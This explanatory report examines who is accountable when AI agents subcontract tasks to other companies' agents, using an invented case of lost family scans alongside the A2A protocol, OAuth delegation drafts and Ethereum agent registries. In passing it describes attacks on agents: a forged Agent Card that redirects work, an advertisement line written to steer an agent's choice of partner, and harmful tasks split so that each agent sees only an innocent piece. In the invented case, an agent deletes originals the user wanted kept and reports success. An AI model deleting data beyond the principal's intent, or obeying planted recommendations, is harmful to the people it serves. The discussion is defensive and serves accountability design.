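# Accountability When AI Agents Subcontract Work to Other Agents

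## How one task passes through the agents of several companies

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions through software tools to complete a task. Some agents give parts of their work to other agents, which may run at other companies and may pass parts on again. A person who asked one company for help can then have three companies working on her files without knowing it. If the work goes wrong, someone has to establish whose agent did the damage and who should pay for it. Harmful requests may also be harder to notice, because each company receives only part of the request, and that part may look innocent.

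*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works. A large language model receives instructions and plans a step. The software around the model carries out the step, for instance by opening a file or sending a message, and returns the result to the model, which plans the next one. Because the plan can change with every result, an agent may bring in another agent halfway through a job, with no person watching.

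The principal is the person or organisation that the work ultimately serves. The operator is the company or person that runs a particular agent and could stop it. The developer built the agent or the model inside it, and may be a different company from the operator. The first agent takes the task from the principal, splits it and passes parts of it to subcontracted agents. A handoff is the transfer of work, with its instructions and data, from one agent to the next. The agents that a task passes through form a delegation chain.

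### Why agents hire, and what they hand over

One reason for an agent to hire another is to use systems it can't access itself. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company, that began as a single agent and grew to include about twenty specialist agents inside one service. A few others had to run outside that service. One held credentials for live systems that the assistant should not have, and another had to change whenever the company's data model changed. The paper adds that customers might also want to connect their own agents, which Eon's assistant could only call, not import, because Eon would never see their code.

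An agent may also delegate because of the volume of work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared six models over 1,200 runs, telling them either to use subagents or to work alone. The models read more of the material when they delegated, although incomplete reviews remained misleading. The subagents were part of the same set-up, so the result explains why an agent would share out work but not why it would go to another company. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists four options: an agent can do the job itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities are fully known, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. The options differ in cost and confidence, and the untried agent may well be the cheapest.

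Delegation, as Tomašev and colleagues use the word, gives another agent a task, the authority to do it, and responsibility for doing it properly. Splitting a task only divides the work. A program that sorts a long list by cutting it into ten shorter ones, for example, doesn't assign responsibility for any of them.

Authority and instructions can be passed on in different forms. A permission to open or delete files is usually a credential that a computer enforces. The conditions on using it may be a sentence in a message, and details can be lost when agents pass it on. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that mentions neither the departure airport nor the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class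 ticket from the wrong city. A form with an empty box for the airport would have made the booking agent ask. Drawing on an empirical study, they attribute roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. Forms help less between companies, because two firms can mean different things by the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised".

### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in them.

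In the first setting, one organisation governs every agent. It sets all the permissions, can read all the logs and can shut everything down. Unlike with a single agent, however, the reasoning behind an outcome is spread across several agents' working memories, and no single record contains all of it. The organisation can fix this by keeping better records, without anyone else's consent.

In the second, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they may have agreed among themselves or accepted from a marketplace. Each company can no longer see into the others' agents or stop them, and its logs end at its own boundary. Once its agent has placed an order or sent out data, the company cannot undo that alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed.

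The third is the open market, where agents hire agents they have not dealt with before and nobody governs the whole. Operators can no longer be sure that there is an identifiable party on the other side. No authority can make every operator register its agents, so an agent that cheats can come back under a new name, and there may be no forum for complaints. Reid and colleagues advise operators to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary. Groups of operators can adopt common standards, but these bind only the operators that join.

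They say a company chooses its setting when it decides where to deploy, but warn that it can misjudge which setting it is in. If a firm builds a help desk for human customers and governs every agent in it, the firm leaves the first setting as soon as a customer sends an agent to ask the questions.

### How much agents hire across companies today

Most of the activity is in the first setting. After talking in mid-2026 to a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, Reid and colleagues called multi-agent coordination by design "rare". The main exception was coding products that launch their own worker agents. When agents do business with another company, the other party is often still a person. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with suppliers' human negotiators, and most of the carriers that negotiate freight rates with HappyRobot's agents are also human. These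 are impressions from interviews and public examples, so they don't support a percentage estimate.

Some companies' agents already delegate tasks to other companies' agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant Celia uses A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, to hand long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way. The foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in its success, and it gives no figures for how much this delegation is used. Huawei's arrangement belongs to the second setting because Huawei decides how agents on its platform communicate.

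*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for the public file in which an agent advertises its skills on the open market under A2A, and found 310 valid files, or about one per 116,000 domains. The count misses agents that companies reach by private arrangement, and it doesn't measure how much work the advertised agents receive. Still, 310 is very few for a protocol with more than 150 supporting organisations, the figure in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Declaring support takes little effort, and the launch of a payment service, such as the one in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), shows only that a company expects a market.

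Agents are widely expected to interact more. Tomašev and colleagues foresee "far more agent-agent interactions", and Reid and colleagues expect agents from different organisations to meet more often as partners, customers and suppliers all deploy them. These are forecasts, and none of the figures above counts jobs that one company's agent gave to another's, or chains of jobs that pass through three companies.

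### The family archive

In this invented case, a woman has decades of family photographs, scanned letters and home films in online storage, in disorganized folders and old file formats. She asks company A's agent to tidy them and keep every original, and gives it full access to the storage.

A's agent hires company B's agent to remove duplicates, and passes on the access and the condition about originals. B's agent cannot compare files in different formats, so it hires company C's agent to convert the older ones. It asks C's agent to bring everything into current formats and leave one version of each file, but does not mention originals. C's agent converts the files, deletes the old versions and reports success. B's agent finishes its part and reports success to A's agent, which tells the woman that her archive is in order. Some weeks later she finds that the original scans and films are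 gone and only compressed copies remain. A data-recovery firm charges her 12,000 euros to get the originals back.

| Party | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Her own instruction; A's message that all was in order | The names of B and C |
| Company A | Her instruction; its request to B, with the condition; B's report of success | Any sign of C |
| Company B | A's request, with the condition; its own request to C, without it; C's report of success | The woman's own words |
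| Company C | A request to convert files and leave one version of each; permission to delete | The condition, and any hint that someone wanted the originals |

Both handoffs included the permission to delete, but only the first included the condition on using it. Tomašev and colleagues give deletion, financial trades and outgoing emails as examples of actions that call for stricter limits because they cannot simply be undone, but nothing in this chain marked the deletion as different from the conversion.

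People use three terms, with different meanings, for what should happen next. One of them, attribution, means establishing which agent, and which operator behind it, caused the loss. Here it would show that C's agent gave the command to delete and that B's agent had dropped the condition. An investigator with only C's logs would find the command but not the omission, and would probably blame C. Only B's records show the omission, and B has the most to lose by producing them.

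Accountability means having to explain what happened and change what needs changing. The woman would reasonably expect this from A, the only company she dealt with, although A's agent deleted nothing and passed her condition on faithfully. Liability is the legal duty to pay the 12,000 euros. It can fall on a company that did not directly cause the loss, or on nobody. A might pay without anyone learning where the condition went missing, or the woman might receive nothing even if the events are perfectly reconstructed.

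### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calling it the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers relied on hierarchical or collective responsibility, but he thought both distorted the idea of moral responsibility. He instead defended personal responsibility, using a causal and a volitional criterion.

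In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds people responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In the archive case, this test applies to the operators, since nobody can punish an agent or make it answer for itself. All three operators meet the causal part of the test, because the originals would have survived if A had withheld the power to delete, if B's agent had repeated the condition, or if C's agent had asked before deleting.

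A might excuse itself by arguing that any other duplicate-removing service would have made the same mistake. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one party, it works for all of them, and then no one is responsible. C will plead ignorance, with some justification. But ignorance is an excuse only when it is not negligent, and Thompson holds people responsible if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. Engineers already report such losses. At Eon, Schifter found that handoffs dropped both the identity of the person asking and the evidence behind an answer until the company added them itself, so an operator can hardly claim that the loss of a condition was unforeseeable.

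Thompson concedes that this has limits, because the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes that an organisation name people in advance to oversee its structure. They should know enough to see defects, be independent enough to report them, and take the blame if they fail to.

That remedy suits a ministry or an oil company, which exists before and after the accident. A chain that agents put together at run time may exist for only a few minutes. Nobody designed the combination of A, B and C, A's operator did not know that C was in it, and no one could have appointed an overseer for it beforehand. People designed only the rules by which each agent picks its partners and the permissions it may pass on. Outsiders can influence even how an agent applies those rules. Under A2A, an agent can hire another based on its advertisement, without human review. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues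 found a live advertisement for Einstein, a cryptocurrency analysis agent, that included the line "Einstein should be the top recommendation". If an agent hires Einstein because of that line, the seller is already partly responsible for the choice.

### What one piece of a task reveals

The second question concerns misuse. C's agent received a request to convert some files and leave one version of each, with permission to delete. If the principal had been someone who had broken into the family's storage and wanted the originals destroyed, C could have received the same request, word for word. C could not have told the two principals apart by screening that request alone, because the difference lies in a part of the task that never reached C.

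Tomašev and colleagues describe this with a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. For current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone. In a long chain, each agent can then forward a harmful task within those limits without examining it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop at an ambiguous request and either challenge whoever sent it or ask for a human to check. That would have helped in the archive case, because B's agent had the condition and could have supplied it. It helps much less when a principal has split the task on purpose. C's agent can ask B's, but B's agent may know no more, and the principal, who alone knows the whole task, has a strong reason to lie.

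Sending more context down the chain would help each agent judge its task, but it would also reveal more private information. A family would not want company C to know whose letters it was converting or why. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks with little context are the ones a principal can safely give to less trusted agents. Reid and colleagues' controls against leaks include giving each agent as little data as possible.

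## Delegation records in the A2A protocol and OAuth

An investigator looking into the lost family scans would want to know what each agent asked and allowed the next one to do. Under A2A, the request goes in a message and the permission goes in an access token, usually under OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that let one website access a user's account on another. Both leave records, but the woman's condition about keeping originals could be missing from all of them.

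### A handoff under A2A

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and had a minor update in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* by AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents. The protocol's designers assumed that an agent would have very little information about the agent it hires. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the hiring agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans. It gets a description of the other agent, an identifier for the job and the stages the job passes through.

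The description is the Agent Card, the public advertisement that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted. Before A's agent hires B's, it fetches B's card and reads the agent's name, skills, web address and login requirements. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to include a name and a description, but makes the entry for the organisation that provides the agent optional. A card can therefore meet the standard without naming the operator, whom the woman would need to find.

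The provider can also sign the card. A digital signature is a string of characters computed from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The same card can be written with different spacing or a different order of entries, so the signer puts it into a standard form before signing, and the client does the same before checking. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends but doesn't require that clients verify a signature before trusting a card.

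*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address so that the work goes to them. The client can detect the change by checking the card's signature if it has a record of which key the real provider uses. But an attacker can also sign a false card with their own key, and that signature will be valid. Ghumare therefore separates checking the signature, which shows that nobody altered the card, from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

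A's agent then sends its request in a message. B's agent may answer directly or open a task, which is A2A's unit of work. B's side gives the task an identifier and reports when the work starts, finishes or fails. An optional second identifier groups related tasks. If B's agent passes work to C's, the same steps repeat, and C's side issues a new task identifier. A2A reserves no field for the task that led to the new one. B's agent can list the earlier task in its message for context, but it doesn't have to. If it leaves this out, B's own records may be the only link between the two tasks.

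C's agent would also get little information about where the request came from. A2A labels every message from the hiring side as coming from the "user", even when an agent sent it. B's request, which omitted the condition, would carry the same label as an instruction the woman typed herself.

The record of an A2A conversation may have gaps. The agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and it may omit those sent before the task opened. Status updates can also be lost when a connection drops. The specification says that messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". The agent should return finished work separately, as files or data attached to the task, so the work may be recorded more reliably than the instructions behind it.

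A may not be able to fill the gaps by asking C. Every agent must restrict access to its tasks under rules that its operator sets. Ghumare advises operators to give the same answer when a task doesn't exist as when the caller isn't allowed to see it, since different answers would let strangers find tasks by guessing identifiers. This is sound advice, but A's agent might then be unable even to confirm that C had worked on the archive.

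Operators can keep better logs with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A program writes a timed entry, called a span, for each operation. Spans that belong to one request share an identifier, which can travel with the request to the next company. Ghumare recommends labelling spans with A2A's task and context identifiers from the start. But OpenTelemetry is optional in A2A's software kit, and when a request crosses several systems, each layer has its own logging. Even if all three companies used the same format, the woman would need them to hand over their logs.

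### Asking for permission in the middle of a task

Under A2A, an agent can stop a task and ask for authorisation, for example because it lacks a credential or wants a person to approve a destructive action. It changes the task's status to "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. The agent that hired it can satisfy the request, refuse it, negotiate or turn to someone else. If the hiring agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up. A request from C's agent could pass through B's and A's agents to the woman.

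B's agent could have answered such a question without consulting her, but C's agent had no reason to ask. It already had permission to delete, and A2A leaves each operator to decide which actions need approval.

AGNTCY quotes a working draft of the specification, under which the protocol does not define an approval's "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics". So even if the woman clearly says yes, A2A doesn't settle whether she approved deleting one film or every old file, whether her approval ends tonight or next year, or how she could withdraw it. The change of status grants nothing by itself, and an agent may not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task. The operator, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol has to supply the missing rules. The credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, because if it were passed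 down the chain unprotected, every agent along the way could read it.

AGNTCY points out that an A2A request also has no standard field for choosing one of the skills listed in an Agent Card, so the receiving agent works out what to do from the text. A program that enforces a company's rules therefore has no named operation to check when the request arrives. It can act only later, when the agent calls a specific tool, such as a delete command.

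AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender lists the actions and files it expects the work to involve. The receiving agent would treat this list as a limit and never as proof of permission, because otherwise any sender could give itself powers by listing them. If B's agent had listed only the creation of new files, C's agent would have had grounds for refusing to delete the old ones. But B's agent was trying to produce one version of each file, so it might well have listed deletion too. The extension is only an illustration, and nobody had registered such an extension when AGNTCY described it.

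### Access tokens and the "act" claim

OAuth lets people grant access without sharing their passwords. When the woman lets A's agent into her storage, she logs in with the storage provider and approves what the agent may do. The provider's authorisation server then gives the agent an access token. The agent presents this token each time it asks to open or delete a file, and the resource server, which holds the files, checks the token before allowing the action. The token covers only certain actions, known as its scope, and expires after a set time.

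Many tokens are short signed texts made up of named entries called claims. For example, one claim identifies the user and another gives the expiry time. An agent can't change a claim without invalidating the signature.

A's agent could just give B's agent a copy of its token. Unless the provider had tied the token to a key that only A's agent holds, the copy would work, and the provider's logs would attribute everything B's agent did to A's. RFC 8693, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, offers a better way. An agent exchanges its token at the authorisation server for a new one, in which an "act" claim names the agent now acting for the user. These claims can nest, so C's agent could hold a token with this inside:

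```json
{
  "sub": "the woman",
  "act": {
    "sub": "C's agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "B's agent",
      "act": { "sub": "A's agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the current agent, and the inner ones identify the agents that acted before it, so the token records all three agents.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps. The claim lists the agents but not the limits that applied at each handoff, so a resource server can't tell whether an agent in the middle tightened or loosened them. Only the authorisation server writes the list, so there is no independent proof that B's agent agreed to bring in C's. There is also no procedure for pausing a handoff to ask the user.

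### A signed record for each handoff

Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, propose a second claim, "delegation_chain", which lists a record for each handoff, newest first. To bring in C's agent, B's agent would send the authorisation server its own token, the identity of C's agent and the permissions it wants to pass on. The server would check that B's token is valid and allows delegation, that the permissions don't exceed B's, and that C's agent is genuine and active. It would also reject requests more than about five minutes old, to prevent anyone from copying one and sending it again later. If these checks passed, it would issue a token for C's agent with a new record at the top of the list.

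If the woman's storage provider had used this system, and A's and B's agents had signed their handoffs as the draft recommends, C's token would have contained the following two records.

| Entry | First handoff | Second handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating agent | A's agent | B's agent |
| Receiving agent | B's agent | C's agent |
| Time | 10:02 | 10:09 |
| Scope (optional) | Read, write and delete files | Read, write and delete files |
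| Policy (optional) | None | None |
| Summary (optional) | "Remove duplicate files" | "Convert old files to current formats" |
| Reference to the original consent (conditional) | The woman's approval at 10:00 | The woman's approval at 10:00 |
| Delegating agent's signature (recommended) | A's agent | B's agent |
| Authorisation server's signature (required) | Storage provider | Storage provider |

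The woman's own grant to A's agent has no record in the list. It is the root authorisation, to which both records refer.

Each identity is an address that leads to the agent's public key, so others can check its signature. The times must be in order. A policy, which neither agent used here, is a set of rules that a computer can enforce, such as permission to check the stock of one item in a shop. The consent reference can lead to a stored record of what the user saw and did. In the draft's example, a user pressed a button to confirm "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The example also includes a note that this permission led to a delegation of inventory operations, an interpretation that a user might dispute.

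The two signatures protect against different kinds of cheating. If only the authorisation server signed, someone who took over the server could invent a handoff, and B could deny a real one by claiming this had happened. B's own signature makes that denial much harder. The server's signature on the token prevents C's agent from hiding B's involvement, because it covers the whole list of records and removing one would invalidate it.

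### Why permissions may only narrow

Liu and colleagues allow an agent to pass on the permissions it has, or fewer. If P stands for the set of actions that each party may take or allow, the rule for the archive is

P(C's agent) ⊆ P(B's agent) ⊆ P(A's agent) ⊆ P(the woman),

where ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to". Without this rule, an agent allowed only to read the archive could obtain a token that let a second agent delete files. If one operator ran both agents, it would have given itself a power that the woman never granted. The rule also limits what an attacker can do by taking over an agent far down the chain.

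The rule would not by itself have saved the archive, because it allows an agent to pass on permissions equal to its own, and both A's and B's agents passed on the power to delete. The draft's shopping example shows a more careful handoff. The first agent passes on operations on a cart and inventory, and the second passes on only a stock check for one item. If B's agent had asked for a token that allowed only reading and creating files, the storage provider would have blocked the deletion.

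A's agent could have protected the originals with a policy that allows an agent to delete a file only if a byte-for-byte identical copy remains. B's agent could still have done its job by removing exact duplicates. It could not have dropped the policy when it brought in C's agent, because removing a restriction widens the permission. Even though B's message left out the condition, the storage provider would have refused to delete the old scans, since a file in a new format is never identical to its source.

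This works only if the storage provider can enforce such a rule. Policies are optional in the draft. Computing whether one complicated policy is narrower than another may be impractical, or even impossible. In that case, Liu and colleagues let the resource server rely on the authorisation server's signature instead of repeating the comparison. Simple lists of permissions avoid the problem, but they can't express a condition like the woman's.

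The draft also recommends asking the user before an agent brings in a new agent, before high-risk operations such as deleting data, and, unless an existing agreement covers it, before a handoff to another organisation's system. If asked, the woman would have seen the identity of C's agent and the permissions it would receive. But "Convert old files to current formats" sounds harmless, and she might have approved it quickly. She might also have given standing approval for such handoffs, in which case the server could skip the question.

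The delegating agent is also supposed to open the approval page in the user's browser, but B's agent has no contact with the woman. It could use A2A's pause to send the question up through A's agent. AGNTCY has its own approval system, and it lists a link between that system and A2A's pause as something developers still have to build.

### What the archive's records would prove

With these records, an investigator would know that A's agent authorised B's at 10:02, that B's agent authorised C's at 10:09, and that both passed on the power to delete. The storage provider could supply all of this without B's cooperation.

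However, someone would have to keep the records. Liu and colleagues recommend tokens that expire after 5 to 15 minutes, but the woman noticed the loss weeks later. By then, the token would help her only if the storage provider had saved a copy or logged its contents.

The records would not show which agent deleted the files, because all three had permission to do so. The investigator would need the storage provider's deletion log, including the token presented for each deletion. That log would identify C's agent, but not why it deleted the files. The investigator would find the reason in the free text of the requests, where the condition about originals was left out.

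The summaries in the records would not fill this gap. The draft advises agents to keep them minimal and not to describe the user's intentions in detail. If A's agent had nevertheless written "Remove duplicates, keep all originals", comparing the two summaries would have exposed the omission. But an agent may leave the summary out, and the authorisation server doesn't see the message that the summary should match.

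Some handoffs of work would leave no record, because "delegation_chain" tracks only access. B's agent could have downloaded the old files, sent copies to C's agent for conversion, and then replaced the originals itself. C's agent would have needed no token for the woman's storage, so the list would have ended at B, even if C's agent had ruined the pictures with a bad conversion.

### Branching chains and company boundaries

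The draft covers only linear chains. The delegating agent in each new record must be the one that received authority in the previous record, so the list can record only one path. Suppose A's agent had also hired company D's agent to write captions, and D's had hired C's to read the handwriting on old scans. Two paths would meet at C's agent. It could hold a separate token for each job, but neither token would show whether the agent had used material from one job in the other. Liu and colleagues leave such "diamond-shaped" delegation to possible later extensions. This is a serious restriction, because an agent that divides a task among several others can easily produce this shape.

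Long chains can also make a token too large for web servers to accept. Each record typically adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five handoffs could add as much as 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of headers per request. The draft recommends a default maximum of five handoffs. Alternatively, the authorisation server can store the chain and put only a link to it in the token.

The archive is an easy case in one respect, because all three agents requested access to the same storage and one authorisation server could see and sign every handoff. When a chain crosses into systems with their own authorisation servers, each server has to trust the signing keys of those before it. Companies on a shared platform can arrange this in advance, but agents on an open market may not have that option, and some projects there use blockchain registries to identify agents instead.

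The draft is inconsistent about signatures at these boundaries. In one passage, each record keeps the signature of the server that issued it, but in another, the receiving server re-signs the earlier records with its own key. Under the second approach, anyone who checks the token has to trust the last server's account of all earlier steps, except those the delegating agents also signed.

Registration is another obstacle. According to AGNTCY, someone normally has to register an agent with a partner company's authorisation server and manage a secret for it before it can call the partner's agent, and repeat this for each agent and partner. Another IETF draft would let an agent use a web address as its identifier, and the server could look up the agent's public keys there. This would establish who controls the address, but a company would still have to decide whether to trust them.

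Withdrawing permission is also harder across company boundaries. If the woman revokes her original grant, every token derived from it becomes invalid. A single authorisation server can cancel them directly, but a server at another company may not receive notice of the revocation before the tokens expire, which is one reason to make them short-lived.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete record reveals a lot to companies that may not need it. C's token would identify the woman and show that B was working for A. C's operator could use this to approach A directly and offer a lower price. Liu and colleagues warn that the full network of relationships between agents can be sensitive where companies compete. The token also goes down the chain to C, and the woman and A, who would most want to know about C, never receive it.

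An authorisation server can reduce the exposure by giving each company a different pseudonym for the same user, so that they can't easily combine what they know about her. Liu and colleagues suggest storing the chain on the server to save space, and this could also hide B's customers from C if the server controlled who could open the link. The companies would then have to trust the storage provider with a record of who works for whom. The trade-secret objection is therefore stronger against sending the full chain to every subcontractor than against storing it in case of a dispute.

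Messages are harder to handle because they can reveal a dropped condition but may also quote the family's letters. A2A's security guidance recommends audit trails for sensitive operations, but it also recommends logging as little personal information as possible and giving users a way to request deletion. An operator that follows the privacy advice strictly may have no record of the messages when a dispute begins weeks later.

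One compromise would be to keep a signed fingerprint of each message, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The authorisation server could store the fingerprint without receiving the message itself. If C later produced B's request, an investigator could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it was the original. But the fingerprint would be of little use if both companies had deleted the text.

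### Progress towards a standard

The "delegation_chain" proposal by Liu and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official force. In early July 2026 the IETF's tracker listed it, still in its first version, as an individual draft, which means no working group had adopted it. It is due to expire on 8 December 2026. Internet-Drafts last six months at most unless their authors replace them, so expiry alone would not mean the IETF had rejected the idea.

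In July, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), with one new co-author, continued the work in a companion draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*. It describes how delegation records could work together with policies, evidence of consent and identities that cross company boundaries, and it expires on 7 January 2027. Both drafts rely on a method for carrying identity between organisations that is further along. The IETF (2026) asked for final comments on that method by 11 May 2026.

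*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a competing design from Huawei, would let an agent sign a narrower token for the next agent without contacting the authorisation server each time. The resource server would check the whole sequence of tokens when the last agent presented it. Handoffs would be quicker and would not depend on the authorisation server being available. But that server would no longer be involved in each handoff, so it could not stop B's agent and prompt the woman about C.

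In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center invited comments on a possible project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents. The paper proposes work and sets no requirements for operators.

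## An open agent market: ERC-8004 and ERC-8183

OAuth's delegation records depend on authorisation servers that the companies trust. Two draft standards for Ethereum are meant for agents that don't share such a server. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so no single company can alter or delete an entry. It also runs small programs, called smart contracts, that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. To take part, a person or an agent needs only a wallet, an address on the ledger controlled by a secret key. Creating one is free and doesn't require a name.

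ERC-8004 helps an agent find other agents it doesn't know and decide whether to trust them. ERC-8183 holds the payment for a job until someone has judged the work. An agent can use either standard without the other.

### Three registries

People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. ERC-8004's first two registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, and by September they were on more than twenty networks.

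The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it, which may include its A2A Agent Card. The registry can prove that a file belongs to a token but, as Ethereum's *ERC-8004* notes, not that the advertised skills work or that the agent is harmless. The file has no field for the operator's legal name.

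In the reputation registry, any wallet can rate an agent unless the wallet belongs to the agent's owner or to someone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with more detail, such as a proof of payment. An early draft required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer and limited ratings to between 0 and 100, but the version now in use does neither.

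The validation registry is for work that needs a closer check. An agent asks a named validator to examine the work, and the validator posts a result. For example, the validator might put up a deposit, which it would lose for a false report, then repeat the job and compare the outputs. The designers wanted the level of checking to rise with the value at risk, so ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis. Singh reports that the developers withdrew this registry for rework, and in September 2026 the official deployment still didn't include it.

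### One job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines three roles. The client pays for a job, the provider does it, and the evaluator decides whether the work deserves payment. Suppose B's agent hires C's agent under this standard to convert the family's old files for 20 euros.

B's agent creates the job with a description, a deadline and an evaluator. It can name C's agent as the provider immediately or collect bids first. Either agent may propose a price, but only B's agent can pay. When it pays, the contract checks that the price is still the one B's agent expected, so nobody can raise it at the last moment. The contract then holds the 20 euros in escrow as a digital token, so neither agent can take the money until the job ends.

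| State of the job | What has happened | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | B's agent has posted the job | B's agent, by paying or cancelling |
| Funded | The contract holds the 20 euros | C's agent, by submitting work; the evaluator, by rejecting the job; anyone, once the deadline has passed |
| Submitted | C's agent has handed in its work | The evaluator, by approving or rejecting it; anyone, once the deadline has passed |
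| Completed | The evaluator has approved, and C has the money | Nobody |
| Rejected | B's agent cancelled, or the evaluator rejected the job and B got its money back | Nobody |
| Expired | The deadline passed and B got its money back | Nobody |

The evaluator can be a third party, a program or the client itself. If B's agent is the evaluator, it can take the converted files, reject the job and recover the 20 euros. In that case, C lacks the protection that Crapis and colleagues attribute to escrow, which is that the client can't withdraw the money alone once the provider has started work. C can also lose its fee if an independent evaluator does nothing, because B gets a refund after the deadline even if C's agent submitted its work on time.

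C could not appeal, because the standard has no dispute procedure. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring deposits for valuable jobs. Instead of trusting each other with the money, B and C have to trust the evaluator, who may be another stranger.

The client can also attach a program, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps. A hook could check the provider's identity, reject providers with poor ratings, or report the outcome to ERC-8004's reputation registry. A hook can't block a refund after the deadline.

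### Escrow and the lost originals

C's agent did exactly what B's agent asked, so an evaluator would probably have approved its work, and the contract would have paid C. If the two standards had been connected as Crapis and colleagues recommend, C's agent would also have received a good rating for the job in which it deleted the originals.

Escrow could have been more useful for the job that A's agent gave to B's, because that request included the condition about originals. A's agent could have recorded a fingerprint of every file beforehand and chosen an evaluator to check for the same fingerprints afterwards. The evaluator would have found them missing and rejected the job. This would not have brought the originals back, but the woman could have learned of the loss that day instead of weeks later.

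A refund would not have covered her loss either. Rejecting C's work would have returned 20 euros to B, and rejecting B's work would have returned A's fee to A. The woman was not a party to either contract. The data-recovery bill was 12,000 euros, 600 times C's fee, and a contract can't pay out more than it holds.

The ledger would have preserved the wallets, the times and the job description as evidence. If B's agent had put its full request in the description, B could not have deleted it later. But anyone can read the ledger, so an operator protecting its customers' privacy might put only a reference there and keep the request elsewhere. Like A2A, ERC-8183 doesn't require a job's record to identify the job it came from. An investigator could connect the two jobs if B used the same wallet for both, but B could easily have used a new one.

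### Registered agents and the people behind them

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026, revised October) examined whether an agent could rely on these registries when choosing an agent it didn't know. The study covered every identity and reputation entry on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains, from the registries' launch on each until 13 May 2026. The data included 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

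| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

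Xiong and colleagues counted any valid file that declared a service, although the study's abstract describes the listed services as live. The share of agents that would answer a request could therefore be even lower.

On Ethereum, 53% of the registered agents had no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but few files listed a service, and tens of thousands of agents had the same description of a trading agent. Ownership was also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Concentrated ownership is not necessarily a sign of deception, because some platforms register agents for their customers. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

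The registry has grown since then, but most of its entries still don't lead to a usable file. *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) counted 1,172,447 registrations by November, on a different set of networks. Only 87,754, about 7.5%, had a valid file that could be retrieved.

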